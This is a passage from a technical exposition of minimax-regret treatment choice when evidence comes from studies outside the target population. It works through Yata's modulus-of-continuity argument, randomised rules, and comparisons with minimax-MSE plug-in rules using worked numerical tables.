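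Take C = 0.5 and consider a state in which the welfare difference is 0.571 and the effect in study 2's population is 0.071. Its mirror image has both signs reversed, so the new policy is the right choice only in the first state. If the policy maker knew that one of these two states was true, the most reliable way to tell them apart would be to pick the one that makes the data more likely. That choice depends only on the sign of a weighted average of the studies' estimates, with each study's weight proportional to its effect in the first state divided by its squared standard error.

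The probability of a mistake depends on the strength of the studies' combined signal, ε, which is the square root of the sum of each study's squared ratio of effect to standard error. Here ε is the square root of 0.571² + (0.071/0.5)², or 0.588, and the probability of a mistake is Φ(−0.588) = 0.278 in both states. A rule that errs less often in one state must err more often in the other, so every rule has a regret of at least 0.571 × 0.278 = 0.159 in one of the two states.

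Other pairs of states give other minimum levels of regret, and Yata looks for the highest. The tool is the modulus of continuity, which Donoho introduced for estimation problems. It is a function ω(ε), defined as the largest welfare difference in any allowed state with a signal strength of at most ε. Yata first rescales the data so that every observation has the same standard deviation σ. The highest minimum is then

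the largest value of ω(ε) × Φ(−ε/σ), for ε between 0 and 0.752σ.

A stronger signal makes mistakes rarer but allows a larger welfare difference, so each mistake can lose more welfare. In the example, dividing each estimate by its standard error makes σ equal to 1. As long as ε is at most C, the effect in study 2's population can be zero, so the whole signal comes from study 1 and ω(ε) = ε. A larger welfare difference forces the effect in study 2's population above zero, so that study also adds to the signal and ω rises more slowly than ε. With C = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

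| Signal strength (ε) | Largest welfare difference, ω(ε) | Probability of a mistake, Φ(−ε) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.115 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.154 |
| 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.159 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.155 |

In Yata's version of the argument, each "one-dimensional subproblem" contains a state, its mirror image and every state on the straight line between them. The hardest subproblem is the line with the highest minimax regret. For signal strengths up to 0.752σ, the ends of the line are the worst states on it, so the two-state calculation gives the right answer. Longer lines are no harder, so the search can stop at 0.752σ.

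The best rule for this line, the hardest subproblem, also minimises worst-case regret over the full set of states, even though the policy maker does not know that the truth lies on the line. The full set contains the line, so a rule's worst-case regret over the full set cannot be lower than over the line, where no rule can get below 0.159. The best rule for the line weights the studies in the ratio 0.571/1 to 0.071/0.25, which gives study 2 a weight of 0.33. According to the formula s × η(b/s), its worst-case regret over all states is also 0.159, the lowest possible.

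The argument would not have worked with an easier line. On the line that ends at a welfare difference of 0.5, with an effect of zero in study 2's population, the best rule uses study 1 alone, and no rule has a worst-case regret below 0.154. But in the full problem that rule has a worst-case regret of 0.170, because the state where its regret is highest is not on the line. Most of Yata's proof shows that the two values are equal for the hardest line.

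The same reasoning explains why study 2 gets zero weight at C = 1. The hardest pair of states there has welfare differences of 0.752 and −0.752, and the effect in study 2's population is zero in both states. Study 2 therefore produces the same distribution of estimates in either state and cannot help distinguish them, however precise it is.

In general, let τₖ* be the effect in study k in the hardest state. Yata's rule for the non-randomised case is to adopt the new policy when

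sum of (τₖ* × estimate from study k / σₖ²) ≥ 0.

This rule is minimax-regret when σ exceeds about 0.80 × ω(0)/ω′(0). Here ω(0) is the largest welfare difference possible when every study effect is zero, and ω′(0) is the slope of ω at that point. If the data identify the welfare difference, as in the example, ω(0) is zero and the condition always holds. When it fails, the minimax-regret rule randomises. Under the Lipschitz class with a single nearest study, the condition means that C times the distance to that study must be less than about 1.25 times its standard error. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that the rule is then essentially unique, with weights in proportion to

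(t* − C × dₖ) / σₖ², or zero if this is negative,

where t* is the welfare difference in the hardest state and dₖ is the distance from study k to the target. A study counts only if its effect would still be positive in that state.

Yata's theorem assumes normal estimates with known variances, a welfare difference that is linear in the unknown effects, and a set of states that is symmetric and convex (any mixture of two allowed states is also allowed). It does not require invariance, so it can cover effects with a limited range. An earlier result by Stoye, for one study and effects between −1 and 1, is a special case. In Stoye's problem, the policy maker follows the sign of the single estimate whenever the rule does not randomise, so the exact size of the allowed gap does not matter. Yata points out that this robustness is not general, because with several studies the weights depend on the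 bound.

Yata revised the paper in March 2025, and the current abstract still describes the rule as optimal among all decision rules. Opocher's 2026 review cites the 2025 version and gives the same maximisation and sign rule.

### Is the worst case plausible?

Minimax regret can tailor a decision to a state that nobody expects. Opocher notes that theorists often prove their worst-case results with degenerate distributions that would be implausible in most empirical settings, and describes this as a drawback of assuming little and deciding before seeing the data. As one remedy, Opocher suggests recomputing the worst case using only the distributions that remain possible after seeing the data, which would combine minimax and Bayesian ideas.

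In the two-study example, the size of the worst welfare difference is 0.571, which is not extreme when the study in the target population has a standard error of 1. The gap between the populations is harder to defend, because in the worst state it is always as large as the bound allows. The rule with v = 0.33 is also the rule of a Bayesian who gives probability one half to each of the two hardest states, a prior that no real policy maker holds.

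The objection is stronger when several studies come from outside the target population. Suppose two such studies have standard errors of 1 and 0.5, and no two of the three populations differ by more than 0.5. In the worst state, both study populations differ from the target by 0.5 in the same direction. Splitting the weight between the studies then does not reduce the bias, so the minimax-regret weights minimise noise and put 0.8 on the more precise study. Ishihara and Kitagawa compare this solution with a Bayesian one that treats the two study populations' gaps from the target as independent. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayesian solution puts 0.71 on the more precise study, because independent gaps partly cancel.

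A supporter of minimax regret can reply that independence is also an assumption. If both trials took place in countries richer than the target, the gaps may well have a common cause. A policy maker with good reason to think the gaps are unrelated has information that the Lipschitz class leaves out, and should use it. The criterion is meant for policy makers without such information or a credible prior. This reply seems fair for two or three studies. It is less convincing for a large and varied collection, where the worst case requires every gap to be as large as possible and in the same direction.

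Some numerical evidence suggests that the minimax-regret rule also performs well away from its worst case. Ishihara and Kitagawa took 30 studies whose effects lay on a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, and calculated the highest regret of several rules at each welfare difference. For all the rules compared, this regret peaked at a difference of around 0.25. The minimax-regret rule had lower regret than the minimax-MSE rule and a hierarchical Bayes rule at almost every difference, including those far from the peak. The calculation uses the worst slope for each welfare difference, so it answers only part of the objection.

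### Does regret depend on the options?

Regret compares a choice with the best available alternative, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised the criterion on these grounds in 1954. Suppose a government must choose one of the programmes in the table below, which shows the welfare gain from each.

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
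| Training | 4 | 0 |
| Wage subsidy | 1 | 2 |
| Public employment | −5 | 6 |

If only training and the subsidy are available, training has a maximum regret of 2 (in a weak economy) and the subsidy has a maximum regret of 3 (in a strong one), so the government chooses training. Adding public employment as an option raises the best gain in a weak economy from 2 to 6. The maximum regret is then 6 for training, 4 for the subsidy and 9 for public employment. The government now chooses the subsidy, even though the new option has the highest maximum regret of the three. A Bayesian who maximises expected welfare would never switch from training to the subsidy just because public employment became available.

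The problem cannot arise while there are only two policies, because there is no third option to add. Allowing more complicated decision rules does not bring it back, because regret compares each rule with the better policy in each state, so a rule's regret does not depend on which other rules the policy maker considers. This reply holds for the two-policy problem but does not address how the two policies were chosen. A government that leaves out a feasible third policy may get a different answer from one that includes it. Defenders can say that this is reasonable, since how much a choice loses depends on what else was possible, but that will not satisfy someone who wants a stable ranking of policies.

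### Does a worst-case criterion ignore the data?

Savage directed his charge of ultrapessimism at the maximin criterion, which maximises the lowest possible expected welfare. This criterion leads to inaction. If welfare is measured as a gain over the existing policy, never adopting the new policy yields zero in every state, while any rule that sometimes adopts it has a negative expected gain in some state where the new policy is harmful. This is true even of a rule that adopts only when the estimate exceeds 10, because noise can produce such an estimate. The highest guaranteed expected gain is therefore zero, and the policy maker can achieve it by keeping the existing policy whatever the data show.

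*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves a general version of this result. It applies whenever the lowest possible welfare under the existing policy is the same in the states where that policy is better as it is across all states. If welfare under both policies is unknown and can be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically gives no guidance, because every rule has the same worst-case welfare.

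Minimax regret avoids this outcome because it also counts missed improvements. If the new policy could be better by 100, never adopting it has a regret of 100, and the Lipschitz class puts no upper limit on the possible improvement. A policy maker who wants to keep worst-case regret finite therefore has to respond to the evidence. Theorists have debated whether maximin is more prone to ultrapessimism than minimax regret in general. The same paper concludes from the known solutions that the problem is more serious for maximin in realistic decisions.

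Minimax-regret rules can still ignore useful evidence, as the two-study example shows. Suppose C is still 1, but study 2's estimate is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.01. The welfare difference is then almost certainly above 0.4, so the new policy is the right choice, but the minimax-regret rule gives study 2 no weight. If the true welfare difference is 0.5, study 1's estimate is negative 31 per cent of the time, and the policy maker then rejects the new policy despite the evidence from study 2 that it is better. Regret in that state is 0.15. This is below the maximum of 0.17, so correcting the mistake would not lower maximum regret.

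The policy maker could fix this with a small exception: adopt the new policy whenever study 2's estimate is above 1.1, reject it whenever the estimate is below −1.1, and follow study 1 otherwise. The exception would cause a mistake only if study 2 were wrong by more than ten standard errors, so the increase in worst-case regret is negligible. Under the strict criterion this rule is inferior to using study 1 alone, but a sensible policy maker would prefer it.

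## Why the minimax-regret rule randomises under a loose bound

In the two-study example, study 1 came from the target population, and the minimax-regret rule never randomised. Now suppose nobody ran study 1, so the policy maker has only study 2's estimate, Y, with a standard error σ of 0.5. The policy maker also knows that the target effect lies within k of the effect in study 2's population. The two populations are one unit apart, so k equals the smoothness bound C.

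Montiel Olea and colleagues state the solution for this case. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the policy maker should adopt the new policy when Y is positive. If k is larger, one minimax-regret rule is to adopt it with probability

Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − σ²)).

With a standard error of 0.5, the rule randomises once k exceeds 0.63. If study 2 reports 0.3 and k is 0.5, the policy maker adopts the policy for certain. If k is 1 instead, the square root is 0.62 and the policy maker adopts with probability Φ(0.3/0.62), or 0.69.

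| k | Probability of adoption if Y = 0.3 | Probability of adoption if Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For large k the square root is close to 0.80k, so any given estimate moves the probability less and less away from one half.

With a single study there are no weights to choose, and the minimax-MSE plug-in rule acts on the sign of Y whatever k is. The two rules are identical up to the threshold. Beyond it, the plug-in rule still adopts the policy with certainty on an estimate of 0.3, while the minimax-regret rule may adopt it with probability close to one half.

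### Why a predictable choice is costly

If k = 1 and the policy maker acts on the sign of Y anyway, regret is highest when the target effect is 0.83 and the effect in study 2's population is −0.17. The new policy is better in that case, but the estimate is negative 63 per cent of the time, so regret is about 0.525.

In that state the study's estimate has the wrong sign on average, and the policy maker chooses correctly only when sampling noise pushes it above zero. If the policy maker adds to Y a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.62, then acts on the sign of the total, the probability of a mistake falls to 58 per cent. This is equivalent to the randomised rule above, because the probability that the total is positive, given Y, is Φ(Y/0.62). Yata interprets the general rule in the same way.

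When k = 0.5, the worst state has a target effect of 0.57 and a study effect of 0.07, so the study's estimate has the correct sign on average. Noise can then only cause mistakes, so adding more raises regret. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that their formula for worst-case regret, s × η(b/s), still holds with artificial noise if s includes that noise. The formula gives the following values.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Worst-case regret if k = 0.5 | Worst-case regret if k = 1 |
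|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 | 0.525 |
| 0.37 | 0.263 | 0.507 |
| 0.62 | 0.283 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.629 |

The threshold is the value of k at which the study effect in the worst state is zero. When k is larger, the best amount of added noise raises the total standard deviation from σ to 0.80k, which brings the study effect in the worst state back to zero.

When k is 1, no rule can have a maximum regret below 0.5. If the effect in study 2's population is zero, the target effect could be 1 or −1, and Y has the same distribution either way. A rule that leads to adoption with probability p then has a regret of 1 − p if the target effect is 1 and p if it is −1, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. For general k, the lowest possible maximum regret is k/2, which the randomised rule attains.

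Yata's explanation is that a non-randomised rule is predictable when σ is small relative to k. The estimate hardly varies between samples, so the state of the world almost completely determines what the rule recommends. Suppose k is 1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the study effect is −0.05 and the target effect is 0.95, acting on the sign of Y is wrong almost every time, and regret is 0.95. With the randomised rule, the policy maker is wrong 52 per cent of the time and regret is 0.50.

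Randomising helps only a policy maker who averages a rule's regret over the coin toss in each state of the world, then judges the rule by the state where that average is worst. A Bayesian acts on the sign of the posterior mean and never gains by randomising. The main disagreement is over whether to plan as if someone were choosing the state to defeat the policy maker, even though nobody is.

The argument does not depend on sampling noise. When the target effect was known to lie between −0.2 and 0.8, adopting the new policy for everyone risked a loss of 0.2. Applying it to 80 per cent of the population hedges against both extremes, with a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the effect is −0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is 0.8.

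### Other forms of the threshold

The threshold goes back to Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*. Stoye considered trials that may mislead even when they are large, because some participants did not comply with their assigned treatment or because the sample came from a selective part of the target population. In the model, effects lie between −1 and 1. If the effect in the trial population is θ, the target effect lies between aθ − b and aθ + b. When b is below 1, the minimax-regret rule is to act on the sign of the estimate if σ is at least 0.80 × b/a, and otherwise to adopt with probability

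Φ(Y / √(2b²/(πa²) − σ²)).

Suppose a trial with a yes-or-no outcome represents 80 per cent of the target population, and nothing is known about the effect on the rest. Then a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and the policy maker randomises whenever the standard error is below 0.20. Nearly any real trial is that precise. With 145 people in each arm, the standard error is at most 0.06, and if the estimate is 0.1, the policy maker adopts the policy with probability 0.70. Stoye (2007) had already found, in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, that a policy maker with missing outcomes can achieve minimax regret by randomising between two rules.

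These thresholds are special cases of Yata's general condition that the policy maker randomises when σ is below 0.80 × ω(0)/ω′(0), where ω is the modulus of continuity. With a single estimate, ω(0) is k and ω′(0) is 1, so the policy maker randomises when k exceeds 1.25σ. In Stoye's model, ω(0) is b and ω′(0) is a. In general, ω(0) is half the width of the identified set when every study effect is zero. With enough data points, a polynomial model reduces that set to a single point, so a policy maker who trusts the model never randomises.

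When one of several studies is closest to the target and the bound is past the threshold, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* gives minimax-regret rules that use only that study. If all study effects are near zero, the closest study alone determines how large the target effect could be. In an example calibrated to the job-training trials, the closest study is 7.5 units from the target with a standard error of 3.9, and another is 7.9 units away with a standard error of 2.4. With C = 2.5, which is well past the threshold, the policy maker ignores the second study, although it is more precise and almost as close.

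Because the threshold depends on k relative to σ, a larger sample can turn a certain decision into a randomised one, which is hard to explain to a minister who paid for the larger study. With k = 0.5 and a standard error of 0.5, the rule adopts the policy with certainty at an estimate of 0.3. If study 2 had four times as many participants, its standard error would be 0.25, and the rule would adopt with probability 0.83 at the same estimate. The extra data would lower worst-case regret only from 0.253 to 0.250, since most of the remaining regret comes from the gap between the populations.

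The sudden switch at the threshold comes from minimising average regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) studies the same single-estimate problem but minimises worst-case mean squared regret, and finds that the policy maker should always treat only a fraction of the population. If k is zero, the policy maker treats 81 per cent of people when the estimate is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.5. The fraction moves towards one half as k grows, without a threshold.

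### Many optimal rules

Past the threshold, adding normal noise is only one way to reach the minimum. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. A second one makes the probability of adoption rise in a straight line:

- reject the new policy if Y is below −ρ;
- adopt it with probability (Y + ρ)/(2ρ) if Y is between −ρ and ρ;
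- adopt it for certain if Y is above ρ.

The number ρ is the positive solution of ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)). With k = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is 0.94. At an estimate of 0.3, the probability of adoption is then 0.66 under the second rule and 0.69 under the first. At an estimate of 1, it is 1 under the second rule and 0.95 under the first. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

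The criterion allows this freedom because it restricts the rule tightly only when the study effect is near zero. There, the average probability of adoption must be one half, and it must rise by 1/(2k) for each unit that the study effect rises. When the target effect is k above the study effect, regret exceeds k/2 at slightly positive study effects if the probability rises more slowly than this, and at slightly negative ones if it rises faster. With k = 1, the required slope is 0.5, but acting on the sign of Y gives a slope of 0.8. Away from zero, regret only has to stay below k/2, and many rules meet that condition.

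The straight-line rule randomises over the narrowest range of estimates among minimax-regret rules that depend on the same estimate, treat positive and negative values symmetrically and respond most strongly near zero. In the example that range is −0.94 to 0.94, whereas the rule with normal noise randomises at every estimate. The straight-line rule also fits the estimated identified set, Y − k to Y + k, in that the policy maker always adopts if the whole interval is positive.

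The normal-noise rule lacks this property. Suppose sampling noise is negligible, k is 1 and the study effect is 1.5. The target effect is then between 0.5 and 2.5, so the new policy is certainly better, yet the policy maker adopts it with probability only 0.97. The resulting regret is at most 0.08, far below the worst case of 0.5, so it does not raise the rule's maximum regret.

An analyst can also use the least-randomising rule to find how large k could be before the policy maker should start to randomise. The same paper suggests this for regressions that may omit an important variable, where k is the largest bias the omission could cause. With an estimate of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.5, the estimated interval includes zero once k exceeds 0.3, but adopting the policy with certainty remains optimal until k reaches 0.66. For an estimate of 1, the two limits are almost the same, at 1 and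 1.05.

### Profiled regret

Worst-case regret cannot rank rules that all attain its minimum. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* therefore also compares them by profiled regret, which is a rule's highest regret when the effect in the closest study's population is held fixed. The values for k = 1 and σ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Study effect | Sign of Y | Normal noise | Least-randomising | Coin toss |
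|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The least-randomising rule is never worse than the normal-noise rule here, and the paper proves that this holds for a wide range of k and σ. For values where it fails, the least-randomising rule still does better when the study effect is far enough from zero. Tossing a coin regardless of the data is worse than either rule, except when the study effect is zero. Under ordinary regret, by contrast, partial identification leaves every rule undominated, including the coin toss.

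In the first column, acting on the sign of Y is slightly worse than the minimax-regret rules when the study effect is near zero, but much better when it is 1. A policy maker who thinks effects of that size are common could reasonably prefer it to randomising. Profiled regret does not determine which approach to choose, because neither is better at every study effect.

### Large samples

Montiel Olea and colleagues let k shrink with the noise to justify the normal model as an approximation, and this meant they also had to choose which study effects to examine closely.

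Suppose instead that k stays at 1 and the analyst examines study effects very close to 0.5. In the limit, the policy maker knows that the target effect is between −0.5 and 1.5, and the remaining variation in the data is irrelevant to the decision. The best rule is then to adopt with probability 0.75 whatever the estimate is, which doesn't help the policy maker decide how to respond to an estimate.

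Hirano and Porter examined states with a welfare difference close to zero, but under partial identification any study effect between −k and k is compatible with a welfare difference of zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues choose a study effect of zero, where the welfare difference can lie anywhere from −k to k and the data are least informative about which policy is better. If k also shrinks, the limit is the normal problem above, with the same threshold.

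In practice the analyst can treat the reported standard error as exact. The theory multiplies both k and the standard error by the square root of the sample size, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A study with a standard error of 0.5 and a k of 1 is past the threshold whether it has 100 participants or 10,000. The main results cover models with a finite number of parameters and guarantee good performance only near the hardest study effect.

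### Lotteries, fractions and the price of refusing both

Officials may be unwilling or unable to decide by lot. A lottery among individuals removes the equal treatment that an all-or-nothing policy guarantees. Ishihara and Kitagawa note that ethical or legal constraints can prevent randomised trials in some places. Such constraints could also rule out allocating a programme by lot.

The usual reply is that a probability of 0.69 can mean giving the programme to 69 per cent of people. The government then doesn't have to toss a coin over national policy, and the outcome is less risky. If the study effect is zero and the target effect is 1, deciding by a single coin toss loses either 1 or nothing, while treating half the population loses 0.5 for certain. Treating a randomly chosen half would also amount to a trial in the target population, which could inform later decisions.

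The reply does not answer the fairness objection, because someone still has to choose the 69 per cent, and the theory assumes that the choice is random. A single random draw for everyone would preserve equal treatment but lose the hedge. Reading the probability as a fraction also assumes that treating one person does not affect another. This may not hold for job training if trained workers take jobs that untrained workers would have got. The gain from treating 69 per cent of people is then not 69 per cent of the gain from treating everyone.

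Forbidding lotteries would not raise the minimum worst-case regret by much, because a policy maker could use the last decimal places of the estimate as a source of randomness and the rule would still technically be non-randomised. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* calls such rules unattractive and unnatural, since a higher estimate could lead to rejection where a lower one led to adoption. It is more useful to compare the minimax-regret rule with sensible non-randomised rules, such as acting on the sign of a weighted average.

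Ishihara and Kitagawa calculate the most that this restriction can raise worst-case regret under the Lipschitz class. Let r be the largest possible bias from the closest study divided by that study's standard error. If r is at most 1.25, the restriction does not raise worst-case regret. If r is larger, the best weighted-average rule has a worst-case regret of at most 2η(r)/r times the minimum over all rules.

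| Bias-to-noise ratio (r) | Largest possible increase in worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 59% |

The increase stays below 100 per cent because, as r grows, the worst-case regret from acting on the sign of the closest study approaches k, and the minimum over all rules is k/2. At a ratio of 2, the increase seems small enough that administrative convenience could justify it. At 10 it is substantial, and an official who refuses to treat only a fraction of the population needs a stronger reason.

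Extra studies can reduce worst-case regret without a lottery, because the noise in a less precise study can replace the lottery's randomness. The earlier example had two studies from outside the target population, with standard errors of 1 and 0.5. When no two populations differed by more than 0.5, the best weighted average gave the more precise study a weight of 0.8. If that limit is 0.75, Ishihara and Kitagawa's formula gives it a weight of only 0.44 and the less precise study 0.56. This noisier average lowers worst-case regret from 0.383 to 0.375, the same as the best randomised rule would achieve.

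## What the plug-in rule loses when the bound is correct

If the policy maker knows the true smoothness bound and uses it to build either rule, the plug-in rule (here based on the minimax-MSE estimate) cannot have lower worst-case regret than the minimax-regret rule. The size of the gap depends on how MSE and regret each weigh bias against noise.

### What a unit of noise is worth

A weighted average of the studies has maximum bias b and standard deviation s, with ratio a = b/s. The policy maker can often reduce s by shifting weight to studies that are more precise but less like the target, but this raises b. Each criterion implies a limit on how much b can acceptably rise for each unit reduction in s.

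For mean squared error, the calculation uses b² + s². Lowering s by a small amount δ reduces this sum by about 2sδ, and raising b by δ increases it by about 2bδ. A small reduction in noise therefore offsets an increase in bias s/b, or 1/a, times as large. This ratio is very large when bias is close to zero, so the minimax-MSE estimator always has some bias if that reduces noise at all.

Regret depends on the probability of a mistake in the worst state. If the welfare difference there is t, the estimate has a mean of t − b, which is u = (t − b)/s standard deviations above zero, and the policy maker errs with probability Φ(−u). Raising b by a small δ lowers u by δ/s, and lowering s by δ raises u by uδ/s, so a small reduction in noise offsets an increase in bias only u times as large. Changing the weights also shifts the worst t slightly, but this has no first-order effect on regret because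 the worst t maximizes regret.

If the estimate's mean is close to zero, extra precision hardly helps, because the estimate still falls on the wrong side of zero about half the time, whereas reducing bias shifts the mean.

The value of u follows from the condition that t is the worst welfare difference. A larger t makes each mistake more costly but less likely, and the two effects balance when

Φ(−u)/φ(u) = u + a,

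where φ is the standard normal density.

| Bias in standard deviations (a) | Bias accepted per unit of noise removed, mean squared error (1/a) | Bias accepted per unit of noise removed, worst-case regret (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

The regret rate starts at 0.752 and reaches zero when a is 1.25. Beyond that point it is negative, so extra noise lowers worst-case regret. A policy maker with a single study should start to randomise at the same threshold.

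The regret rate is below 1/a for every value of a. Ishihara and Kitagawa show this numerically, but a short proof also exists, using the same inequality as a proof by Yata. Suppose u were at least 1/a. Then u + a would be at least 1/a + a, which is never less than 2. But the left side of the condition above is always below 1.25 for positive u, so the two sides could not be equal.

Ishihara and Kitagawa use the difference in rates to show that the minimax-MSE weights can be improved. Those weights already balance bias against noise at the rate 1/a, so a small shift that removes bias and adds noise leaves mean squared error unchanged to first order. Noise matters less for regret, so the same shift reduces worst-case regret. The argument applies whenever such a shift is possible.

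### The frontier between bias and noise

The argument about small shifts shows which direction improves the weights but does not identify the best ones. Yata finds them with a 1995 result by the statistician Mark Low, which identifies the linear estimator with the smallest maximum bias at each level of noise. These estimators form a frontier, which Yata indexes by the signal strength ε, the quantity used earlier to find the hardest pair of states. As ε increases, noise falls and maximum bias rises.

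Yata states in Proposition 1 that the minimax-regret rule has a smaller ε than the plug-in rule, so its estimator has no more bias and no less noise than the minimax-MSE estimator. The result holds for any convex, symmetric set of states for which the minimax-regret rule does not randomise, provided the modulus of continuity ω is differentiable and rises at zero.

The proposition and the exchange rates describe the same thing. If every estimate is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the estimator at signal strength ε has

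s = ω′(ε) and b = ω(ε) − ε × ω′(ε).

Differentiating both shows that removing one more unit of noise adds ε units of bias at that point on the frontier. The minimax-regret rule stops reducing noise where ε equals u, and the minimax-MSE estimator continues until ε equals 1/a.

In the two-study example, study 1 comes from the target population, and study 2 is more precise but comes from elsewhere. With C = 0.5, the first bit of weight on study 2 adds 0.5 units of bias per unit of noise removed. This marginal ratio rises to 0.59 at a weight of 0.33, where the minimax-regret rule stops, and to 1.41 at a weight of 0.67, where the plug-in rule stops. With C = 1, the ratio starts at 1, which is already above 0.752, so the minimax-regret rule gives study 2 no weight. The plug-in rule gives it a weight of 0.44, where the ratio is 1.35.

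The two rules can make the same decision even when their ε differs. In the one-estimate problem of Montiel Olea and colleagues, they are identical up to the threshold for randomising. They also agree in the earlier example with two studies from outside the target population when the gap between any two populations is limited to 0.5. Both rules then minimise noise. If the limit is 0.75, only the plug-in rule still minimises noise, but the rules' worst-case regret differs by just 2 per cent.

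### A guarantee for any number of studies

Ishihara and Kitagawa prove that the plug-in rule's worst-case regret is at most 1/η(0), or about 5.88, times the smallest worst-case regret among rules based on a weighted average. The guarantee holds for any number of studies and any number of characteristics used to measure distance.

The proof compares worst-case regret, s × η(b/s), with the root mean squared error, the square root of b² + s². For any weights, worst-case regret is between 0.17 and 1 times the root mean squared error. The lower limit holds because η starts at 0.17 and then rises by more than 0.2 for each unit of a, whereas 0.17 × √(1 + a²) starts at the same value and never rises by more than 0.17 per unit. For the upper limit, Ishihara and Kitagawa use the fact that η never rises by more than one per unit of a, together with its value of 1.05 at a = 2. The guarantee then takes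 three steps:

- The plug-in rule's worst-case regret is at most its root mean squared error.
- That error is no larger than the root mean squared error of the minimax-regret weights, because the minimax-MSE estimator has the smallest one available.
- The root mean squared error of the minimax-regret weights is at most 5.88 times their worst-case regret.

The guarantee is crude, mainly because of the first step. Worst-case regret comes close to the root mean squared error only when bias is many times larger than noise. An analyst who has computed the minimax-MSE estimator knows its a, and can replace that step with the exact worst-case regret. The ratio is then at most

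η(a) / (0.17 × √(1 + a²)).

This limit rises with a, again because u is below 1/a. It is about 2.1 when the estimator's maximum bias equals its standard deviation, and lower when the bias is smaller.

These limits compare the plug-in rule with other weighted averages. Under the Lipschitz class with a single closest study, ruling out randomisation raises the minimum worst-case regret by a factor of less than two, so the plug-in rule's worst-case regret is less than 11.8 times the minimum over all rules. Below the threshold for randomising, the factor of 5.88 also holds relative to the minimum over all rules.

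### Thirty studies on a line

To see how large the loss is, Ishihara and Kitagawa computed the rules for 30 studies at evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1, each with a standard error of 1. In their first design, the target is at 0.1 and the effects lie on a straight line with a slope between −C and C.

They compared the plug-in rule with two alternatives. The least-squares rule fits a line to the estimates and acts on the sign of the line's value at 0.1. The hierarchical Bayes rule acts on a posterior mean, using a prior that gives 95 per cent probability to slopes between −C and C. The table shows each rule's worst-case regret divided by that of the minimax-regret rule.

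| C | Plug-in (minimax-MSE) | Least squares | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 2.14 |

Least squares has no bias here, because the true relationship is a straight line. But its prediction is noisy, because the target is near one end of the line, where an error in the fitted slope has a large effect. An analyst can reduce the noise by shrinking the fitted slope towards zero, which introduces bias. The first bit of shrinkage adds about 2C units of bias per unit of noise removed. When C is 0.1, this ratio is 0.2, well below 0.752, so the minimax-regret rule shrinks the slope, and least squares has 30 per cent more worst-case regret than that rule. When C is 1, the ratio is 2, and the minimax-regret rule is essentially least squares.

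The minimax-MSE estimator shrinks the slope in every case. With C = 1 it multiplies the slope by 0.73, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.26 but introduces a bias of up to 0.11. Its root mean squared error is lower than that of least squares, but its worst-case regret is 41 per cent higher. With C = 2 it shrinks the slope much less, and the gap in regret narrows to 28 per cent.

The Bayesian rule multiplies the slope by only 0.41 when C is 1 because its prior gives low probability to slopes near 1 or −1, and those slopes determine its worst-case regret. But no rule has lower average regret under that prior, so the figure of 2.28 counts against the rule only if one distrusts the prior.

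The second design uses the Lipschitz class, so the effects can take any shape whose slope stays within C, and it places the target at 0.5. The plug-in rule's ratio is 1.01 when C is 0.1, and 1.17 when C is 1 or 2. The hierarchical Bayes rule, with a prior suited to this class, has ratios of 1.02, 1.30 and 1.26 at the same three values of C.

Both rules use only studies within a certain distance of the target, and the way these distances change with C explains why the ratio of their worst-case regrets repeats at 1.17. When C is 1, the distance is about 0.47 for the plug-in rule and about 0.25 for the minimax-regret rule, so the minimax-regret rule leaves out half of the studies. Doubling C shortens both distances in the same proportion. The ratio of bias to noise then stays at about 0.71 for the plug-in rule and 0.28 for the minimax-regret rule, and the worst-case regret of each rises by the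 same percentage. The ratio of regrets should therefore stay near 1.17 whenever there are many evenly spaced studies on both sides of the target and C is large enough for both rules to leave out the furthest ones.

The plug-in rule can still be the better choice for a policy maker who expects large effects. In the straight-line design, the minimax-regret rule had lower regret at almost every welfare difference, but Ishihara and Kitagawa report that this does not hold under the Lipschitz class. With C = 1, the plug-in rule's highest regret is lower than the minimax-regret rule's once the welfare difference exceeds about 0.35. At a difference of 0.5, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the minimax-regret rule. Mistakes are rare at differences this large, and the plug-in rule makes fewer of them because it is less noisy.

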